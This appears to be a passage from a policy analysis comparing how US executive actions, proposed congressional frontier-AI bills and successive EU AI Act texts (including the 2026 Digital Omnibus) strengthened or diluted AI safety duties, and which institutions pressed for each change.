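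The Force soon began making demands anyway. In October it told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord remains nonbinding (Semafor, in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

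Developers' duties grew over the year, at least on paper. In June the government offered to examine a model's cyber capabilities if the developer agreed. By December the companies had promised audits and controls by set dates, and an intelligence chief was helping to supervise them. But a company that missed a date would not be breaking the law. The companies also helped write the terms, a role that Commerce, the NSA and the other agencies would normally have.

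### Departmental bargaining or presidential preference?

The diffusion framework is a strong counterexample to the idea that bargaining between departments explains these outcomes. If bargaining explained them, policy should stay fairly stable while the same departments share power under the same statute. Between January and May 2025, the statute and the departments involved stayed the same, but the President changed, and the rule was gone within four months. But the new President had also appointed new department heads, so the departments' own preferences may have changed too.

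The H200 decision suggests the same conclusion, since Trump announced the sale before BIS wrote the conditions. The timing of the changes to the frontier order is also suggestive. Officials had negotiated a text with a 90-day window, Trump objected to that text in public, and the next version shortened the window to 30 days.

Bargaining probably explains more about who got the work. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury kept their places in the order through the postponement, and only Commerce's position changed, when a mention of its Secretary was added. Commerce had an obvious reason to care about that mention, while Trump and the technology executives did not. But this is one small edit in one leaked draft, so it is weak evidence.

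Presidential preference is also easy to overuse as an explanation. Trump allowed more powerful chips to go to China in December 2025, cut back a voluntary testing scheme in May 2026 and put intelligence officials in charge of a safety accord that autumn. Anyone can look back at each decision and conclude that he must have wanted it. A better test is whether he stated a preference first, as he did with the H200 chips and, more vaguely, with the May draft. For the June controls on Anthropic, the public evidence of who wanted what is an unnamed official's complaint.

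Departments still influence the disputes that the President settles, because presidents rely on them for information and for the options to choose from. But the President's power to decide means that a safety duty can survive months of negotiation between agencies and then shrink after a few phone calls. The two-agency model described earlier leaves out presidential intervention.

### Three bills that would put the regulator in Commerce

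Congress could make these duties harder for a president to change. By early December 2026, members had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation scheme and the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who evaluates models | Main safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
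| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with testing before internal or external use |

The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest. Its sponsors first set it out in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The danger of such research is that AI systems improve one another faster than people can check them. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models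 take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July with backing from both parties, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, which strengthens protection in those states, but the change lost the bill Obernolte's formal sponsorship, at least for now.

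The bills would change the balance between Commerce and the security agencies. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers. Hashim and colleagues describe no comparable role for the NSA, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security in any of the three bills. Independent organisations would evaluate models under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, and the government's own evaluators would do so under the SAFE AI Act. The bills could still require Commerce to consult security agencies, but a right to comment is much weaker than the power the NSA has now.

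One argument for Commerce is that it already has CAISI, which according to Görgen has nominally carried out 40 pre-release model evaluations. Another is that a civilian regulator normally has to take public comments and defend its decisions in court, while an intelligence agency works in secret and can seldom publish what it finds. The NSA's mission is also narrower than the range of AI risks. The tests in the June order address cyber capabilities, and an agency built for spying and code-breaking would have little reason to check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or escapes its developer's control.

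The main argument against Commerce is that its mission is to promote exports and growth. Biber's work on agencies with several goals suggests that safety would lose out whenever it conflicted with them. The lead drafter also usually has an advantage, so a Commerce regulator would shape the detailed standards even if the NSA could comment on them. The controls on Anthropic show that Commerce can be severe, but also how much depends on who runs the department. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have had the Secretary appoint CAISI's director, and the President can dismiss the Secretary at will.

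An agency's capacity to test models may matter more than whether its mission is commerce or security. Commenting on an earlier proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act's design over the other two. Some of the expertise CAISI would need, especially on cyberattacks, is at the NSA, so even a regulator inside Commerce would depend on a security agency to know what to look for.

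## What did the EU AI Act's safety duties lose and gain before adoption?

No single EU official can settle an argument over AI the way an American president can. The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, and each adopted its own version of the European Commission's bill before they negotiated. Those versions show which institution wanted a change, but seldom which ministry or party within it.

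The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the institutions signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex. The comparison below ends with the signed Act and does not cover the amendments of 2026.

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems. An annex lists many of these, including systems for hiring, lending, border control and policing. A company that makes a listed system must manage its risks, check its training data and make sure people can oversee it.

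Spain held the Council's presidency in late 2023. On 24 November it sent the ambassadors of the member states a table setting the first three texts side by side, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). (The Council gives most of its notes on a bill the bill's own title, so only the dates tell them apart.)

| Provision and harm | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 | Who pressed for the change |
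|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security exclusion (all harms) | Excludes purely military systems | Excludes military, defence and national security activities | Same as Commission | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Art. 2) | National governments |
| Live facial recognition by police (mass surveillance, wrongful arrest) | Banned, with exceptions | Wider exceptions | Banned outright | Banned, with exceptions and more safeguards (Art. 5) | Governments for the exceptions, Parliament for the safeguards |
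| Filter for listed systems (unsafe or unfair decisions) | None | Exempts systems with a purely accessory role | Exempts systems without significant risk, after notice to an authority | Exempts four kinds of minor task (Art. 6) | Both legislatures |
| Fundamental rights assessment (discrimination and other abuses) | None | None | Nearly all users of listed systems | Public bodies, providers of public services, some banks and insurers (Art. 27) | Parliament for the duty, governments for its limits |
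| General-purpose models (large-scale accidents and misuse) | None | High-risk duties, which the Commission would adapt later | Duties on all foundation models | Documentation for most models, risk duties above 10^25 training operations (Arts. 51 to 55) | Parliament for binding duties; France, Germany and Italy for self-regulation |

The adopted Act is weaker than the Commission's proposal on the security exclusion and the filter, and mostly stricter on facial recognition. The proposal did not contain the other two duties.

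### Who bargained inside each institution

DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, led the drafting of the first version of the EU's AI duties, after consulting the departments responsible for justice, home affairs and industry. Its work includes building up Europe's digital industry, which makes it something close to an agency for promoting that industry.

About a week before the Commission published its proposal, a draft leaked that required authorisation for remote biometric identification in public places. The published version instead banned police from using it live, with exceptions. The leak doesn't show which department asked for the change. Dozens of members of the European Parliament demanded a ban between the leak and publication, so the pressure may have come from outside the Commission.

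In the Council of the EU, a working party on telecommunications handled the bill. Governments usually send officials from digital or economy ministries to it, so interior ministries had to work mainly through their countries' agreed positions. They had good reason to follow the bill, which touched their own policy fields. The filing codes on the Council's November note include police cooperation and internal security as well as the internal market and competitiveness, but they don't show who changed a clause.

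Ambassadors unanimously agreed on the Council's position on 18 November 2022 and sent it to ministers without changes (Council of the EU, 2022). In a statement the Council circulated a week later, Germany supported the text but asked for improvements (Council of the EU, 2022). The German coalition had promised in 2021 to seek an EU-wide ban on biometric recognition in public places, but its government backed a position that let police use it. An interior ministry that loses the argument at home can still get the rule it wants if enough other governments agree with it.

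The briefing *Artificial intelligence act* reports that the Parliament provisionally gave the bill to its internal market committee, with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei as lead negotiator. The civil liberties committee then won an equal share, and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache became the second lead negotiator. The Council of the EU noted that the committees for legal affairs, industry and culture also had powers over parts of the text. Members of the two lead committees voted together, so neither committee had a veto. This is a weaker form of co-authorship than a Chinese joint rule, which each minister has to sign.

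Party majorities probably mattered at least as much as the committees' remits in shaping the protections in the Parliament's version. Support for those protections extended beyond the civil liberties committee: Benifei, from the internal market committee, also wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition. When the full Parliament voted, the largest centre-right group tried to restore some exceptions and failed. The whole text then passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

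### Exemptions for police and intelligence services

This section first tests the claim that security ministries won exemptions for themselves. The Commission's proposal excluded only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council's position excluded all activities concerning the military, defence or national security, "regardless of the type of entity" carrying them out. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes these exemptions to the will of "a number of Member States".

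The EU had little power to regulate intelligence agencies anyway, because its treaties leave national security to each member government. The Council's phrase about entities matters more for private companies. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Privacy International* that EU privacy law still applied when a government made telephone companies hand over data to its intelligence services. The Council's phrase would stop a similar argument from bringing a spy agency's AI contractors under the Act.

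The Parliament kept the Commission's narrower exclusion. In November 2023 the presidency told ambassadors that the Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's wording. The presidency suggested excluding military and defence systems outright and covering national security only with a sentence protecting governments' own powers. The adopted Act has such a sentence but also restores national security to the outright exclusion, so governments got more in December than the presidency had proposed two weeks earlier.

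The final text restores the word "exclusively", which the Council had deleted, so if an intelligence agency and a police force use the same system, the Act still applies to the police.

The result on live facial recognition is more mixed. This technology compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted or missing people. The Commission proposed banning police from using it in public except to find victims of crime, prevent imminent threats or terrorist attacks, or find suspects in serious crimes. A crime counted as serious if it was among the 32 offences in the EU's arrest warrant law and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

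The Council widened these exceptions. It added threats to health and critical infrastructure, no longer required a threat to be imminent, and let police look for suspects in any other offence with a maximum sentence of at least five years. The Parliament deleted every exception and extended the ban beyond the police.

The adopted Act keeps the exceptions but cuts the list of offences to 16, each of which must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. In an emergency, police can start before a judge or independent authority approves, but they must request approval within 24 hours, a deadline the Commission's proposal did not include. Police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, though registration can wait in an emergency. Two exceptions are broader than in the Commission's proposal. Police can now search for missing adults who aren't thought to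 be victims of a crime, and a terrorist threat may be "foreseeable" rather than imminent.

The presidency proposed a list of 13 offences in November, and the final text added sabotage, environmental crime, and organised or armed robbery.

Some of the best evidence for the claim about security ministries comes from a related ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The Parliament wanted the ban to cover policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The final version covers only workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Interior ministries typically run policing and border control, where the lighter duties for high-risk systems apply instead.

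Police also got exceptions to several of those duties. The Commission's proposal required two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acted on it. Under the adopted Act, police, border and asylum authorities can skip that step where the law considers it disproportionate. Police register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

The Council's papers show what governments offered in exchange for one of these exceptions. A high-risk system normally has to pass a check against the Act's requirements before anyone uses it, and governments wanted to be able to waive this check for reasons of public security. The Parliament wanted a judge to approve each waiver. The Council presidency told ambassadors that this "would not be acceptable for the Council" and suggested restoring the Commission's oversight of waivers, which the Council had earlier deleted.

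In January 2024, the Council of the EU (2024) described the return of the Commission's oversight as necessary "to secure this concession". In exchange for the other police exceptions, governments accepted that data protection authorities, or bodies meeting similar conditions, would supervise police use of high-risk AI.

Security bodies won exemptions, but the role of interior ministries in obtaining them is only inferred. The presidency referred to "Member States", and a prime minister or justice minister may have wanted the same clauses. The result still fits the expectation that co-authors protect their own operations, and fits it better than China's generative AI rule did, since that rule had no exemption for policing. However, the Chinese rule covered only services to the public, while the EU Act also covers public authorities that use AI and so gave police forces duties to be exempted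 from.

### The filter and the rights assessment

The second claim is that economy ministries weakened the duties on companies. The Commission's proposal treated every system on the list as high-risk, but the Council exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and unlikely to cause a significant risk. This filter appears to support the claim. The Council of the EU (2022) also said it had made many of the requirements for high-risk systems "less burdensome".

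The lobby group BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's approach to high-risk classification but was still "gravely troubled" by the overall direction of the law.

But the Parliament wanted a filter too. In its version, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that thought its product posed no such risk had to notify an authority, which then had three months to object. If the company started selling before the three months were up and turned out to be wrong, it could be fined.

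The negotiators agreed on a version in October 2023. As the Council of the EU (2023) explained before those talks, a listed system would be high-risk by default, with exceptions. The final text exempts a listed system without significant risk if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
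- prepares material for someone else's assessment

The company decides whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasoning, register the system and show the document to an authority on request, but it no longer has to wait for the authority's answer. A recruitment company that wrongly exempts its software can sell it until an authority notices.

The negotiators also added a limit that neither legislature's opening position contained. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to predict things such as their performance at work or their behaviour. That probably keeps most software that ranks job applicants under the full duties. Co-authors can negotiate a safeguard that none of them had in its own text, and comparing only the first and last texts would not reveal this.

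The rights assessment was the Parliament's idea. Before using almost any listed system, an organisation would have had to work out whom the system might harm and how to reduce that harm. If it couldn't find a way to reduce the harm, it could not have used the system. Larger organisations would also have had to involve equality bodies, consumer agencies and others, and give them six weeks to reply.

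The Council's position included no such assessment. In July 2023 the Council of the EU (2023) suggested to governments that they might need to be flexible on the issue. By November the presidency was telling them that "some form" of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal. It proposed one that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with", and noted that the issue was closely linked to the bans and the police exceptions. In effect, governments could accept an assessment in exchange for those exceptions.

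The adopted duty to make an assessment covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The November proposal had not named banks and insurers, so the duty grew a little in the last talks. Most private employers who use AI to choose staff don't have to make an assessment. The adopted text also drops the six-week consultation and the duty to abandon a system whose risks the organisation can't reduce.

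Economy ministries had good reason to like both results, but neither result is strong evidence that those ministries caused it. Both legislatures wanted a filter. Much of the burden of the rights assessment falls on public authorities, so interior, health and welfare ministries also had a reason to want it light.

The maximum fine for banned practices rose from 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the Commission's proposal to 7 percent in the adopted Act, while the maximum for most other breaches fell from 4 percent to 3 percent.

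### General-purpose models and the three-country paper

The Commission's proposal focused on how people use AI, which left a gap for models with many uses. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write advertisements or help assess a loan. The Parliament called these models foundation models because other companies build products on them.

Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that in May 2022 governments discussed a text from the French presidency of the Council that defined general-purpose systems and set requirements for them. Under the Council's position that December, some high-risk duties would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had adapted them in a separate act, which it would have 18 months to adopt. A company could avoid these duties by excluding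 all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

The ambassadors had agreed on that text 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Parliament voted half a year after the release, and its version put duties on foundation models directly into the law. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

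By late October 2023 the negotiators were discussing stricter duties for only the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then objected, and in mid-November their governments circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI because the risk lay in those uses, not in the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers of foundation models would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if companies kept breaking the codes.

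This paper is the best evidence that economy ministries tried to weaken duties on companies. The three countries' economy or industry ministers had met in Rome at the end of October to coordinate on AI. But two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had also lobbied against binding rules for foundation models, and a ministry that wants a national champion will ask for much the same text as a company that wants to become one.

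On 28 November the presidency proposed a compromise, which the Council of the EU (2023) described as containing "only very limited obligations" for general-purpose models. The compromise relied on codes of practice, and a footnote suggested mentioning model cards. The footnote closely resembles the three governments' proposal, but this doesn't prove that they were its source, because developers already used model cards.

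| Issue | Presidency's proposal, November 2023 | Adopted Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that triggers extra duties | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 | Stronger |
| Use by 10,000 businesses in the EU | Also triggers extra duties | One factor the Commission can consider | Weaker |
| Evaluation of a model's abilities and risks | All general-purpose models | Only models with "systemic risk" | Weaker |
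| Companies that don't follow a code of practice | Other adequate means, including self-regulation | Other adequate means, which the Commission assesses | Stronger |

The threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough sign of how capable the model will be. A model above the threshold counts as having systemic risk unless its developer convinces the Commission otherwise. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking.

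According to the Council's January 2024 note, the 10^25 threshold was higher than the Parliament had first wanted and lower than the Council's 10^26, which President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had also used. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so 10^25 covered it and 10^26 would not have. The models that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released by then were well below both thresholds. The three governments could accept 10^25 knowing that the extra duties would fall on American companies first.

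Open-source developers got a separate exemption. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which negotiators had on 6 December, the first day of the final talks, exempted models published under a free licence from most duties, but not from those on systemic risk. The adopted Act keeps a version of this exemption. The text marks its changes against an earlier "Commission compromise proposal", so the Commission was still drafting parts of the law more than two years after its own bill had left out general-purpose models. The Commission also gained new powers under the Act, because its AI Office, part of DG CONNECT, enforces the duties on these models.

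France, Germany and Italy got much of what they asked for. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, and most models need little more than documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The three governments had also asked for no sanctions at first, and the Act delays the Commission's power to impose fines by one year. But they lost on the main point, since the duties are binding and apply to the models themselves. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

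The economy ministries weakened the duties on companies compared with what the Parliament wanted. The Act still placed more duties on developers of general-purpose models than the Commission's proposal, which had given them none.

### Duties that the Parliament added

Defenders of the Act respond to both claims by arguing that much of what governments cut was never in the first draft. The Parliament added the rights assessment and binding duties on foundation models. It also proposed several new bans, and governments accepted nearly all of them in part. The Act prohibits companies from indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. It also partly bans inferring characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their personality or profile alone.

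The reply is right about the Commission's proposal, but the answer depends on which earlier version the Act is compared with. The Act is weaker than the Parliament's version on the security exclusion, facial recognition and the rights assessment, and weaker in some respects and stricter in others on the filter and general-purpose models. It is stricter than the Council's version on nearly everything.

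The Parliament may also have asked for more than it expected to get. The presidency said governments had "very limited flexibilities" on the bans, so a complete ban on live facial recognition had little chance. To get the exceptions back, governments accepted a shorter list of crimes, a deadline for approval and a rights assessment. If the Parliament planned this, counting the lost ban as a defeat exaggerates what it gave up.

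The duties on general-purpose models are weaker evidence of what a second author adds. ChatGPT appeared between the Commission's proposal and the Parliament's vote, so a regulator revising its own draft in 2023 would probably have added something on such models, as China's regulator did. The ban on collecting images of faces is harder to explain by new events, because newspapers had exposed the American company Clearview AI for this practice in January 2020, more than a year before the Commission published a proposal without such a ban.

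## Have later EU texts by several bodies weakened those duties?

Most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems had not yet taken effect when the Commission proposed to change them. On 19 November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the Act. The European Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July. The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the Act.

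| Provision and harm | AI Act, 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Law of July 2026 | Change since the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties on listed high-risk systems (unsafe or unfair decisions) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission found that standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | Later |
| Start of duties on AI in regulated products (injuries) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after such a finding, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | Later |
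| Registration of listed systems that a company considers exempt (undetected risks) | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information | Weakened |
| AI literacy (misuse by untrained staff) | Companies ensure a sufficient level as far as they can | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies support its development | Weakened |
| Sensitive personal data for bias checks (loss of privacy, discrimination) | Developers of high-risk systems may use it if strictly necessary | All developers and users of AI may use it if necessary | All may use it if strictly necessary | Privacy weaker, bias checks easier |
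| AI in machinery (injuries) | The Act applies directly | No change | The duties move into machinery law | Depends on later rules |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Stronger |

The law did not change the start dates for the rules on general-purpose models, so it did not postpone the duties to test the most powerful models and reduce their risks.

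### When a delay becomes permanent

Any postponement is dilution as defined earlier, because people go without the protection in the meantime. If faulty software rejects someone for a job in early 2027, the Act's duties on hiring systems do not yet protect that person.

But postponing a duty weakens it less than deleting it does, because several institutions must agree to change the law. A postponed duty takes effect on the new date unless the Parliament and the Council agree to stop it, whereas a deleted duty returns only if the Commission proposes it and both legislatures agree.

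That advantage is lost for systems that reach the market before the new date. The Act already exempted high-risk systems on sale before 2 August 2026 unless their design later changed significantly. The 2026 law moves that cut-off to the new start dates and specifies that a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the cut-off can keep selling identical units without meeting the duties.

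A company that releases software for screening job applicants in November 2027 can still sell the same version in 2029, and the Act's high-risk duties will never apply to that version. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change, since such a change ends the exemption. A company that rewrites its software every few months may lose the exemption quickly, while the maker of a lift or a medical scanner could keep selling an exempt design for many years.

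The postponement can amount to deleting the duties for a private employer's software. It only delays them for systems intended for public authorities, such as software that assesses welfare claims, because the developers and users of those systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The legislators also made the main delay slightly firmer than the Commission had proposed. Under the Commission's bill, the duties could have started earlier if standards had been ready earlier. The final law turns the bill's latest possible dates into fixed ones, which makes planning easier for companies but rules out an early start.

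The duty to mark AI-generated media, which is meant to prevent deception, was delayed much less. Companies whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The Commission had proposed February 2027.

### What the data protection bodies recommended

The Commission formally consulted two bodies about the bill. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The legislators could ignore their advice, so neither body was a co-author.

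*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the aim of simplification but warned against lowering the protection of fundamental rights.

One of the firmest objections from the EDPB and EDPS was to the change on registration. Under the Act, a company that exempts its own system from the high-risk duties must still enter it in a public database. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement. The EDPB and EDPS replied that companies would have an incentive to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". They also argued that the database lets the public see a company's grounds for the claim and helps organisations check a system before using it.

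The legislators kept the registration duty, as the two bodies had recommended, but cut much of the information that the bodies had wanted the public to see. The entry no longer includes a summary of the developer's grounds for claiming an exemption or the list of countries where the system is on sale. An employer can still see which exemption the developer relies on, such as a narrow procedural task, but not why the developer thinks it applies. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

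AI literacy means that staff know enough about an AI system to use it sensibly and notice when it goes wrong. The Act originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. The Commission's bill would have replaced this duty with one for governments and the Commission. The data protection bodies wanted any new public duty to be added to the existing one, and the final law includes both. But companies now only have to take measures to "support the development" of literacy, and the law states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

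The two bodies did best on sensitive data. A developer may need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, but EU law normally forbids developers to process this data. The Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems where this was "strictly necessary". The Commission proposed extending the exception to all AI systems and models and to the organisations using them, and dropping the word "strictly".

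The data protection bodies accepted a wider exception in principle, since systems outside the high-risk list can discriminate too. They asked the legislators to restore strict necessity, limit the exception to serious cases and give examples. The final law restores the word "strictly" and, outside the high-risk duties, limits the exception to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. The law gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits. A company must also show that other data, such as artificial data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

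This change doesn't clearly weaken or strengthen the duties. More companies can now handle information about people's health or ethnicity, which creates a privacy risk but also lets more of them check for discrimination, though the law doesn't require them to. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia quotes Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education technology company Blackboard, as saying that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

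The advice had little visible effect on the delay. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked the legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency, and to keep any delay as short as possible, but the legislators postponed all the main requirements for high-risk systems, including those on transparency.

The two bodies therefore got most of what they wanted on issues that cost companies little, but almost nothing on the most expensive issue. Their influence may be smaller than this suggests, since members of the Parliament or national governments could have wanted the same corrections anyway.

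### Machinery and other regulated products

The largest change for manufacturers affects AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as software that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. Under the 2024 Act, its makers would have had to meet both the Act's high-risk duties and the EU's machinery law. In an announcement reposted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the negotiators described the change as removing overlapping rules.

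The 2026 law exempts machinery from most of the AI Act. In exchange, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, including rules on risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and serious incident reporting. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for other regulated products begin.

If the Commission does this on time and in full, workers will have almost as much protection as under the rules for those other products. But the Parliament and the Council have replaced a direct duty with an instruction to write a new one, and either of them can still veto the Commission's text. If the new requirements are late, there will be a gap in protection.

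Medical devices, toys, lifts and several other products stay under the Act. By August 2027, however, the Commission must also specify which of the Act's duties can be limited for these products because product law already protects people at least as well. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. This new task therefore comes with a safeguard, but someone will have to judge whether, for example, an older rule on a device's reliability is equivalent to a new one on biased training data.

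The law also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people. A company therefore can't avoid the duties just by describing a dangerous system as a convenience.

### Two new bans

The legislators added two bans that the Commission had not proposed. One covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual or nude images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, including nudifier apps. The other covers AI-made child sexual abuse material.

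A company breaks the law if it sells a system intended for either purpose. It also breaks the law if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably. For a general image generator, this is a demanding duty of conduct, since the company must consider foreseeable misuse and respond to reports of it. The prohibition covers people and organisations using a system only if they use it for a forbidden purpose.

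The exceptions are narrow. Police may generate abuse material where national law allows it for an investigation, and developers may test whether their safeguards work.

These bans fit the earlier expectation that duties survive, or even grow, when no co-author opposes them. No ministry or committee had an obvious reason to defend nudifier apps, and banning them costs most of European industry very little. The same package that gave manufacturers more time could therefore include a stricter rule on sexual abuse.

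### Who asked for which change?

The public record mostly attributes wording to whole institutions rather than to the bodies within them. The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March (European Parliament, 2026) and replaced them in June with the text it had agreed with the Council. The four-column table that the Council of the EU and the other negotiators were finalising on 8 May sets out the three institutions' texts and the deal, but it does not attribute wording to particular ministries, Commission departments or parliamentary committees.

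Both the Parliament and the Council added the word "simple" to the bill's aim of applying the rules effectively, so the Commission was not alone in wanting simpler rules. The Commission also wanted to extend several of the Act's concessions for small firms to medium-sized companies. The Parliament added that this should happen only "where appropriate" and without lowering the level of protection, and the final law keeps that condition.

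The explanation for limiting the Act's duties on regulated products appears only in the column for the deal. Like the original Act's safeguard on profiling, this way of narrowing duties emerged from negotiation, and it came with a condition meant to stop it from reducing protection. One side may still have suggested it as a compromise over something it had asked for elsewhere.

These documents do not establish that economy ministries wanted the delay, or that justice ministries or the civil liberties committee saved the registration duty, though the missions of these bodies make both plausible.

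### Guidance that several bodies write together

Two pieces of guidance are closer to a joint text by agencies than the omnibus is. Neither can change the Act, but guidance affects how companies comply with it.

On 19 June 2025, the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) page announced a set of questions and answers on medical devices. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national medical device authorities, wrote it jointly with the AI Board, which represents national governments on the AI Act. The text carries a disclaimer that it is neither binding nor the Commission's official position.

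According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), manufacturers can combine the paperwork and checks for the AI Act with those for medical device law, provided they fully meet both sets of requirements. This avoids duplicate work without removing any duty, so the joint guidance does not seem to have weakened those duties.

OpenRegulatory still listed the document as current in August 2026, but parts of it are out of date. GMP Publishing's *Dual application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based medical devices* gives August 2027 as the date for full compliance, but the omnibus has since moved that date by a year. The advice to meet both sets of requirements in full may also need revising once the Commission decides which duties it can limit. The document was presented as a first set of answers that would be updated. No public draft exists to compare with it.

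The other text, on how the AI Act fits with data protection law, has taken much longer. The EDPB and the Commission's AI Office are writing it, as AZOP's *DMA and GDPR* notes. In May 2025, MLex's *EU Commission, data regulators face uneasy collaboration on AI Act, GDPR interplay* reported that the two had agreed to cooperate closely after some tensions. That November, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025) reported that the head of the EDPS expected the guidelines in early 2026. By March, the aim was to have a draft in the coming months, according to *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In June, Roccia still thought a draft could come soon.

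The two bodies do not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so there is no text to check for weakened duties. The delay may be due to disagreement between the co-authors or to changes in the law. The AI omnibus passed in the summer, and a wider Digital Omnibus that would amend data protection law was still going through the legislature in October, according to Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act* (2026).

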